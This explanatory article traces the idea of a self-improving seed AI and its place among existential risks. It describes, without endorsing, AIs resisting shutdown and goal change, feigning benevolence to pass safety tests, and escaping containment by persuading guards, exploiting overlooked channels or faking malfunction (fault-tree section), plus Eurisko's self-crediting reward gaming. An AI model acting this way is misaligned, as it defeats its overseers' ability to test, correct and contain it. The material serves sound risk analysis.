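# Seed AI as a Route to Superintelligence and Its Place Among Existential Risks

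## What a seed AI is and how it would improve itself

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can improve its own design, including its ability to make further improvements. Its builders give it access to its own workings and enough programming skill to change them. Each change should make it slightly better at finding the next, and if this continues, a system that started well below human ability could end far above it. This process, in which each AI designs a better successor, is called recursive self-improvement.

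Seed AI matters to the study of existential risk because it might lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Most writers call it fast if people would have no time to intervene and slow if they would, though usage varies. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition could be the sharpest economic change on record.

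Writers also disagree about how much human help a seed AI can have. The strict definition allows none. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in an online forum's encyclopedia, describes a system that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Under the loose definition, AI speeds up the work of the people building its successor, but those people remain involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the two versions "maximalist" and "prosaic" in a passage included in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in June 2026 that the strict version does not exist yet and is not inevitable. Figures for how much code AI wrote at a laboratory are evidence about the loose version. They are relevant to the strict version only if the loose version progresses gradually into the strict one, which is disputed.

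### From the child machine to the seed

Alan Turing described much of the idea in 1950, in the paper that introduced his imitation game. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to simulate an adult mind. He expected the first child machines to be poor, and he compared the search for a good one to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He also wrote that a machine could help write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and he expected this in the near future. A year later he told an audience that thinking machines would not take long to surpass human powers.

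I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the remark into an argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

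Good's argument establishes that the machine could design a more intelligent one, but not how large the improvement would be or whether the next would be larger or smaller. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Most later disagreement about seed AI is fundamentally about that premise.

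The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined it and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses every human. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, starts lower, with a seed that is "initially dumber than human" and redesigns itself to become more intelligent.

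That made the project look like something a small group could attempt soon, and Yudkowsky set dates. *The Plan to Singularity* gave 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. He said this was a deadline, not the most likely date. He feared that weapons built with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first, and wanted the AI finished in time to prevent it. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit set up in 2000 to build a seed AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), did make a forecast. It predicted that its final-stage AI would pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, dates the forecast to 2001 and considers it clearly wrong.

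Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from those years, asking readers of his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He returned to the subject, with some reluctance, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue in which a character mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted that a seed AI would take off in 2020. The essay concedes that the futurist was wrong and had put no probabilities on his forecast, but credits him with being wrong clearly enough for the error to be noticed. Garfinkel finds this inadequate because the published self-criticism he knows of deals mostly with the dangers of the early plans and hardly at all with their overconfidence about feasibility. The missed date is weak evidence against the mechanism, which could work on a later schedule, but better evidence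 about how well anyone in 2001 could foresee the engineering.

### The mechanism in *Levels of Organization*

The third part of Yudkowsky's long paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives the fullest early account of how a seed AI would work. The second part sketches a general intelligence made of many interdependent subsystems, and the third assumes that somebody has built one, even if it is weak. The order matters because Yudkowsky did not think a program could bootstrap itself from no intelligence at all. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

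He began from a contrast with evolution. Natural selection can keep a change only if it helps immediately, so it accumulates thousands of small optimizations and almost never reorganizes a whole design. His example was the genetic code, which maps 64 three-letter codons onto 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Several codons are redundant, so an organism could in principle use the spares for new amino acids. But reassigning even one would break nearly every protein already built on the old scheme, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human engineers routinely make coordinated changes of that sort, and a mind with access to its own code could make them to itself.

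Yudkowsky distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. He called human culture weakly self-improving because a constant improver acts on a growing stock of material. Culture grows at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes it easier to get more knowledge, but the brains that do the work have stayed roughly the same for 50,000 years. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the stock also make the improver better. He knew of no example in nature. If a seed AI improves itself in this strong sense, the history of culture or technology gives no guide to how fast it would improve. Yudkowsky allowed that its progress might start out slower than exponential growth, because the early improver is so weak, and might later exceed it.

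Suppose the AI rewrites one of its components, such as the one that decides which memories to retrieve. The AI is now partly the author of that component. If the programmers later make the AI generally smarter, it can improve the component again. Yudkowsky called the first rewrite the beginning of "self-encapsulation" and the second improvement a secondary enhancement. A third round might not follow, and if the AI had rewritten only a few components, the secondary gains would be small and human programmers would still account for nearly all the progress.

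To describe how this might change, he laid out several scales of development, each divided into epochs. Three of them concern self-improvement directly. (The first epoch resembles an optimizing compiler, the standard tool that makes a program run faster without altering what it does.)

| Epoch | What the AI grasps of its own code | What its improvements lead to | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
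| First | Can rearrange code without changing the algorithm | It runs through a fixed set of routines and stops | Programmers; the AI adds no more than a compiler would |
| Second | Sees simple purposes, such as that two data structures do the same job | More computing power buys more gains, at exponential cost for a linear return | Programmers; the AI improves a handful of parts |
| Third | Can link the usefulness of a mental process to the algorithm behind it, and so invent and test new algorithms | Minor improvements are always in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Programmers supply the creativity; the AI may do a significant share of the work |
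| Fourth | Can trace a line from the idea of intelligence down to the source code | Some changes make it smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make similar improvements, but the programmers are better or have more time |

The columns are separate scales, and an AI could be further along one than another. Yudkowsky deliberately ended the table's last column early, remarking that what comes next was close to taboo among AI researchers. In the next epoch the AI's contribution equals the programmers', and in the one after that it exceeds theirs. Open-ended self-improvement follows, in which progress no longer depends on people. The loose sense of seed AI describes the table's lower rows fairly well, while the strict sense describes a stage that the table does not reach. Yudkowsky saw them as phases of one project.

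Whether the AI gets to the open-ended stage depends on what Yudkowsky called the ladder question, which is whether the AI, after climbing one rung, sees enough new improvements to reach the next. He also compared improvements to dominoes. The size of any single improvement matters less than how many others it sets off, directly or indirectly. A row of dominoes with slightly wide gaps stops falling after two or three, but the whole row falls if the gaps are a little narrower. On this view, a small difference in the starting system could determine whether it becomes a useful programming tool or a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where the threshold lies or how fast things would move beyond it.

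He still had reasons to think that the threshold might lie below human level in general ability. He argued that people program badly because their ancestors never needed to program, and he compared a programmer to a painter without a visual cortex who places one pixel at a time. An AI might have a built-in sense for code, as people have for shapes and faces. It could also inspect its own thought processes, which people can do only very crudely, and it would not get bored. He saw no reason for such a system to stop at the human level if it got there. Human intelligence, in his view, is just the first kind good enough to produce computer scientists, so a natural barrier at exactly that level would be a strange coincidence. This is a fair argument against a barrier at the human level, but it gives no reason to expect that each improvement above that level would readily lead to the next.

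A seed AI that can rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite whatever keeps its goals stable. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) addresses this problem by separating three tasks: getting an AI to make a particular decision well, getting it to learn what good decisions are, and getting it to want to learn. Yudkowsky thought only the last was unique to this field. The AI would have to keep wanting to learn through any number of rewrites, including ones that changed its whole architecture, so rules imposed from outside would not work. He advised designers to plan for a hard takeoff, in which an AI reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, as a safety margin, just as a bridge engineer plans for far heavier traffic than anyone forecasts. But he also thought the most likely outcome was a single seed AI with a very rapid takeoff.

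### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In 1999 Yudkowsky named Eurisko, a program the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, as the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored elementary mathematics using a fixed collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, look for a more general version of it". AM rediscovered several familiar ideas, including prime numbers, but then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that new concepts needed new heuristics, which AM could not create.

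Lenat's program Eurisko could revise its own heuristics. Lenat stored each heuristic as a record with separate slots for the conditions under which it applied, the actions it took, its past results and a number for its worth. Mathematical concepts and pieces of a game had records of the same form, so a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic, or itself. The program picked a task, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and adjusted their worth based on the results. If a heuristic kept failing, Eurisko could narrow it, widen it or alter a slot, then try the new version.

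In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and won with an odd-looking swarm of slow, heavily armed ships. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again the next year. He also applied the program to the layout of computer chips. But he estimated that the tournament victory was about 60 per cent his work and 40 per cent Eurisko's, since he regularly went through its results and threw out the bad ones. Eurisko also had a famous failure. It scored heuristics by the discoveries credited to them, and one heuristic rose to a very high worth by looking for valuable discoveries and entering its own name as their discoverer.

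Eurisko then stalled. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown offered an explanation in 1984, mainly for AM. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, which suits elementary mathematics so well that a small random edit to one meaningful definition often yields another. As the definitions grew longer, most edits produced junk. Eurisko's slots made small edits to heuristics productive in the same way, but only as long as the notation fitted the material. Lenat concluded that such programs knew too little about the world, and spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, an enormous hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky instead complains in *Levels of Organization* that the field treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when it should have reused the parts, and guesses that the unavailable source code was one reason. On his own scale, Eurisko looks like a second-epoch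 system, because it could improve the heuristics it used to make improvements, but its gains still tapered off.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, published the design for the Gödel machine in 2003. Unlike Eurisko, which tried changes and observed the results, a Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is worth making. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the design as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

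The machine starts with some ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, what it knows of its environment, its own initial code (the proof searcher included) and a utility function u, which is the reward it can expect to collect from now until the end of its working life. The proof searcher works through possible proofs and looks for one particular kind of theorem about some candidate rewrite:

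u(make this rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching)

When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. To adopt a quicker sorting routine, for example, it must prove that the time saved over its remaining life outweighs both the time lost in switching and the chance that further searching would soon turn up something better. Because this comparison already counts every future rewrite the machine might find by waiting, Schmidhuber could show that any change it makes is optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine can replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher, which may be the first part it replaces.

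Requiring proof keeps a Gödel machine from making changes that are bad by its own criteria, but it also rules out some good ones. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some good rewrites will always be out of the machine's reach. A practical problem arises much sooner. Hardly anyone can prove that a change to a large program will help in a messy environment, so a machine that requires proof may search for ages and change nothing. Eurisko ran but stalled, whereas nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveys the wider class of self-improving software and the limits that the theory of computation sets on the recursive kind.

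### More hardware, faster hardware, better software

Both designs improve code, but a seed AI could also grow in other ways. In 2013, Yudkowsky recast the subject in terms of economic returns and distinguished three ways. A seed AI could obtain more computing power, run on faster computers, or find better algorithms, which correspond in biology to a larger brain, a faster brain, and a better-designed brain.

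Adding hardware is the simplest way to improve a seed AI because it requires no insight from the AI. *Levels of Organization* describes a hypothetical project that shows one striking result, attracts money and rents a machine hundreds of times as large. For comparison, Yudkowsky cited a sixfold growth in prefrontal cortex, relative to other primates, over the five million years between Australopithecus and modern humans. Computing power was then doubling every 18 months, a rate that produces a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. Hardware growth becomes self-reinforcing if the AI earns the money or helps to build the chips.

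Faster hardware lets an AI do more thinking per calendar year. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas a chip in 2002 could execute billions of sequential steps in that time. An AI has to use much of that speed to imitate the brain's parallelism, but whatever remains speeds up its thinking. Yudkowsky's earliest forecast relies on this speedup. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records his 1996 calculation, which pointed to 2021 based on hardware trends and a simple model of machines that improve hardware. The model assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into one calendar year, the following two into six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four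 years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

Infinite speed is impossible, and the model is useful mainly for showing what it leaves out. It assumes that later doublings take no more thought than the first. It also assumes that thinking is the only bottleneck, but chip factories have to be built, and designers who think faster do not speed up construction.

An improved algorithm needs no new hardware and can run on existing machines within hours of its discovery, which is why most recent discussion of very fast takeoff concerns software. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described this case in 2025 as a "software-only singularity". On a fixed stock of computers, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. The assumption about the hundredth doubling matters just as much here, since good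 ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Testing a new algorithm also takes computing power, so a shortage of chips can slow the software loop too.

### From written code to trained networks

Turing, Lenat and the young Yudkowsky all pictured a mind that programmers would write piece by piece, in a form people could understand. The Singularity Institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for this purpose. As late as 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel argues that this picture reflected the AI of its day, when progress came from writing code, and that people who held it underrated the vast amounts of data and computing power that later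 progress has required. Hanson had stressed both in the debate, though he did not foresee today's methods either.

Today's leading systems are neural networks. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines the network and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on enormous quantities of text and on practice tasks. Almost everything that makes the system capable is in the weights, and neither the engineers nor the system can read them the way they could read a program. Such an AI could therefore read its complete source code and learn rather little about how it thinks. *Levels of Organization* classed neural networks as standalone tools that might support the early stages of a general AI but could not substitute for one, a judgement that has not held up. An older version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* came closer to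 the present difficulty when it warned that it might be much harder for neural networks to improve themselves than for systems designed to do so.

A trained AI can therefore try to improve itself the way engineers would, by proposing a new network design or training method, writing the code, preparing the data, running small experiments, and using the results to train a successor. Each full round takes a great deal of computing power and may take months, whereas Yudkowsky imagined edits that took effect at once. It is quicker to adjust an existing network with a brief further round of training, or to revise the ordinary software that supplies its tools and instructions, which can be edited line by line as the early writers imagined. But large gains in ability have mostly come from new training runs.

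This has made the practice more like Eurisko than the Gödel machine. Researchers try a new training method and keep it if the scores improve, without first proving that it will help, and an AI that takes over the job would presumably do the same. It would then have Eurisko's weakness, which is that a program can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The change also blurs the line between the strict and loose senses of seed AI. When the improved system is a successor from a fresh training run, people and machines can share the work in any proportion, and the human share can shrink a little with each generation.

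## The view that seed AI is among the gravest existential risks

People who rank seed AI among the gravest existential risks usually base this view on three claims. Once takeoff begins, it may be too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. An AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to resist changes to that goal. The first system to get far enough ahead may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the world. If all three claims are true, a badly chosen goal in a single system could determine humanity's future.

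The speed of takeoff is the most contested part, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over it at length in 2008. Those who expect a fast takeoff often point to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group built slowly, layer by layer, in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. At an average of 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its starting size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 it grows about four hundredfold. Yudkowsky's row of dominoes has a similar threshold, and one more routine improvement might carry a seed AI past it. But even a very fast takeoff would be dangerous only if the AI then did something harmful.

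### From harmless goals to a hostile AI

Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, warned against assuming that a superintelligence would do something just because it could. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because nobody has given a reason why it would want to bake them. His first example is the inference that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. Optimists make the same mistake when they reason that such an AI could save millions of lives and therefore would.

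In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteract them. Suppose an AI's only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would let it search more moves, and money buys computing power, so it has reason to acquire both. It has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because then it couldn't win. It also has reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal to winning at draughts, because it judges the change by its current goal, and it would win less chess. Improving its own design would help it win too, so a system that nobody intended as a seed AI might try to become one.

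LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions as exceptions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro also expected nearly all advanced systems to protect the measure by which they judge success, which Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic failed to do. He restricted his argument to sufficiently advanced systems, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, takes it to be about AIs of the kind that already exist. That version is easy to refute, since no chess program has tried to buy a bigger computer. But a chess program does not represent computers or money at all, so it is not the kind of system Omohundro meant. His restriction protects the argument from this objection, though it also makes the argument harder to test.

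The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a mind clever enough to take over the world would not necessarily be wise enough to refrain. His orthogonality thesis holds that an AI's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could pursue a foolish goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. This leaves open which goals a real seed AI would be likely to have. If builders reliably gave their systems good goals, the argument would be reassuring, because an AI that resists changes to its goals would also keep good ones. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people.

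Giving an AI good goals is harder than it sounds. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and making human happiness their basic value. But a network that has learned to respond to smiling faces may respond just as strongly to tiny pictures of them, and a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with such pictures. Yudkowsky would class this as a technical failure, in which the builders misunderstand what their system does. He distinguishes it from philosophical failure, in which the system does what its builders intended but their intention was mistaken.

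Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapted the argument to trained neural networks in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use methods anything like today's. Engineers cannot write goals directly into such networks, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to shape an AI's goals much as evolution shaped human appetites. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that accompanied helpfulness in training, but that it could later get in ways that have little to do with human welfare. They want an international agreement to stop development.

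Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody could test such a forecast. All three work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their objection still has some force, because if an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it is biding its time, which makes good behaviour weak evidence against them. Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's case are easier to test. Experiments can show whether training produces goals that the trainers did not intend, and whether AIs act differently when they believe nobody is watching.

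### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI that wants resources poses little threat if it is too weak to take them. It would do better to buy computing time than to steal it, because others could stop or punish it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to describe the position of an AI that could take what it wanted even if everyone else joined forces against it.

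The argument relies heavily on a fast takeoff, because whether any project gets that far ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts relative to the gap between projects. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader's AI becomes superintelligent long before the other project's AI starts its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second AI passes through the same stages six months after the first, and the leader may never have more than a small lead.

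In one rough precedent, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Human leaders often feel they already have enough, dislike staking everything on one gamble, and have to persuade colleagues. An AI with a simple goal that is never satisfied might not be held back by any of these.

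Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that any single actor would keep a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sets out his reasoning. He expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, and he points out that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough. His account fits AI reasonably well so far, but it would be less reassuring in a takeoff lasting days, when breakthroughs would have little time to spread.

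### No second try, and an adversary that plans

People learned to manage cars, epidemics and nuclear reactors largely by making mistakes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that this method is useless against existential disasters because nobody gets to learn from the first one. The point applies equally to asteroids and all-out nuclear war, but astronomers can at least estimate how often large asteroids hit by counting craters and smaller impacts. Yudkowsky noted that no such statistics exist for AI, and considered this a reason for more worry. But a lack of statistics doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely, so it would be safer to conclude that reasonable estimates can differ enormously.

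Unlike most hazards, a hostile AI would also be able to plan. An asteroid can't react to being detected, and a virus can evolve resistance to a vaccine but can't anticipate one. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since its builders would otherwise destroy it. They add that it could be dangerous without bearing anyone ill will, because it may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live.

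Safety tests are much less informative if an AI can pretend to be safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI is equally likely to be hostile or safe, and that safe AIs pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If hostile AIs pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the new AI is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. If hostile AIs understand the test and pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 51 per cent. Rival governments in a nuclear standoff can also plan and pretend, but they want to survive, and neither side is vastly more intelligent than the other.

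Weaker AIs give people some chance to practise, because developers can study their failures and repair what went wrong. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, mentions, for example, a series of hacking incidents involving AI that have made the danger to computer security hard to deny. But he also says leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in just two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly foresaw them. If new failures keep appearing as systems improve, fixing the old ones will not necessarily prepare anyone for the failures of a superintelligence.

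### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to show how a self-improving AI could seize control from humanity. Engineers use fault trees to work out how accidents could happen at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top of the diagram and its possible causes go underneath, joined by AND where all of them must happen and by OR where one is enough. In Barrett and Baum's tree, six conditions near the top must all hold for the catastrophe to occur.

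The tree's first condition is that takeoff to superintelligence is possible, which some computer scientists doubt. The second is that someone creates a seed AI. It could be as capable as a person in every respect, or worse than people at most things but unusually good at AI research. Barrett and Baum also include whole brain emulation and designs partly copied from the brain.

The next condition is that containment, meaning anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, fails. Containment includes limits on self-improvement, isolation from the outside world, and other AIs built to police it. Barrett and Baum say at one point that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then explain that the AI must both take off and escape, which makes better sense, since a superintelligence may still be locked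 up after the limits on its takeoff have failed. It might escape by persuading its guards, by finding a channel its builders had overlooked, or by pretending to malfunction so that they open it up.

An uncontained superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if its goals are unsafe, so human efforts to give it safe goals must also have failed. Barrett and Baum describe two main approaches. Some researchers want a mathematical proof before launch that the AI's goals will stay safe, while others would train the AI as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child, which requires a slow takeoff. Either approach could fail because nobody tried it, the theory was wrong, a programmer made an error, or an adversary interfered.

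The AI must also fail to make its own goals safe. A few writers have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds become cooperative on their own, which Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky all dispute. Finally, there must be nothing that deters the AI from acting on its goals. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage, so for such an AI this condition would hold almost automatically.

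The tree shows that a measure can reduce one part of the risk while increasing another. A seed AI built early will run on slower computers, which may make takeoff easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Enhancing human abilities might let people keep up with a slow takeoff, but enhanced people could also build an unsafe AI sooner.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Each one is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

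| Condition | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Someone creates a seed AI | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Containment fails | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Human efforts to make its goals safe fail | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Nothing deters the AI | 0.95 | 0.19 |

With these numbers, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.19, or roughly one in five. If better containment cut the third figure from 0.80 to 0.40, the total would fall to about 0.10. Halving any other factor would lower the total by the same amount, but the effort required would differ. Halving the last factor would mean deterring more than half of all hostile superintelligences that already have the power to dominate the world, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would do that.

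### How multiplying steps can mislead

Multiplying many probabilities together tends to give a small number, which can be much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him about an even chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. The chances should have been higher at the later stages, because surviving the early ones was good evidence that Trump would survive those too.

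It is easy to make the same mistake with seed AI by treating related failures as independent. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless developer has a 90% chance of failing at containment and a 90% chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe. For a careful developer, each chance is 10%. Each failure therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of both. The correct figure is 41%, because the two failures tend to happen to the same developer. A single chain of events also omits other routes to catastrophe. Barrett and Baum deliberately left out disasters in which no AI seizes control.

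The estimate can also be too high, because leaving out a necessary step amounts to giving it a probability of 1. For example, the tree has no separate entry for whether a superintelligence would pursue goals in the single-minded way that Omohundro described, and a sceptic could reasonably add one. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes the story less likely to be true.

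The structure of the tree can matter more than any of the numbers in it. Barrett and Baum listed four measures that builders might include before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. They did not know whether making the AI's goals safe would require all four or only one. Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently of the others, and nothing done during takeoff makes a difference. Human efforts then fail about 6 per cent of the time if any one measure is enough, and about 94 per cent of the time if all four are necessary. Replacing the 0.50 in the table with these figures gives totals of about 2 per cent and 36 per cent respectively.

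In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and estimated it at about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. Reviewers who worked through the same premises gave totals from 0.00002 per cent to over 77 per cent, but they could at least see which premises they disagreed about.

### Where AI ranks among existential risks

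In 2002 Bostrom listed ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Genetically engineered diseases came fifth and asteroids tenth. Fourth place understates his concern, because a flawed superintelligence also appears in his list of futures in which some advanced civilization survives but achieves only a sliver of what it could have.

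AI has since moved to the top of several lists of existential risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely each of the main hazards is to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions) discussed the probability of human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other.

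| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

One would expect Ord's figures to be higher, since he also counts disasters that people survive but never recover from. AI still ranks first in every column. The groups agree much more on AI's rank than on the size of the risk, and the tournament did little to reduce their disagreement. Superforecasters have proved good at questions that resolve within a year or two, but they may not be good at this one, and neither they nor the experts have a track record on it.

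Surveys of AI researchers give figures in the same range. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, asked only about such outcomes caused by a failure to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The first question covers every case in the second, so its probability should be at least as high, and the answers are probably closer to impressions than to calculations. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for the idea behind Omohundro's drives, so most of them had presumably never weighed the argument described above. Neither survey asked about seed AI in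 particular.

More information about today's AI might not bring the estimates much closer together. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about two conditions in the fault tree: how quickly capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

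### Why rivals might start anyway

A company that believed the pessimists might still go ahead because it expected a competitor to do so. Conitzer encountered versions of this worry in October 2026 at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. His working group was supposed to list the conditions under which proceeding with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes and sorted these into three levels.

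At the first level, self-improvement produces a much more powerful version of today's AI, which easily proves theorems and breaks into computers but can affect the physical world only through equipment that people have already connected. At the second, the AI runs factories and robots and perhaps builds more of them, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the third, it thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp, so they could no more guide it than a dog could advise its family on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

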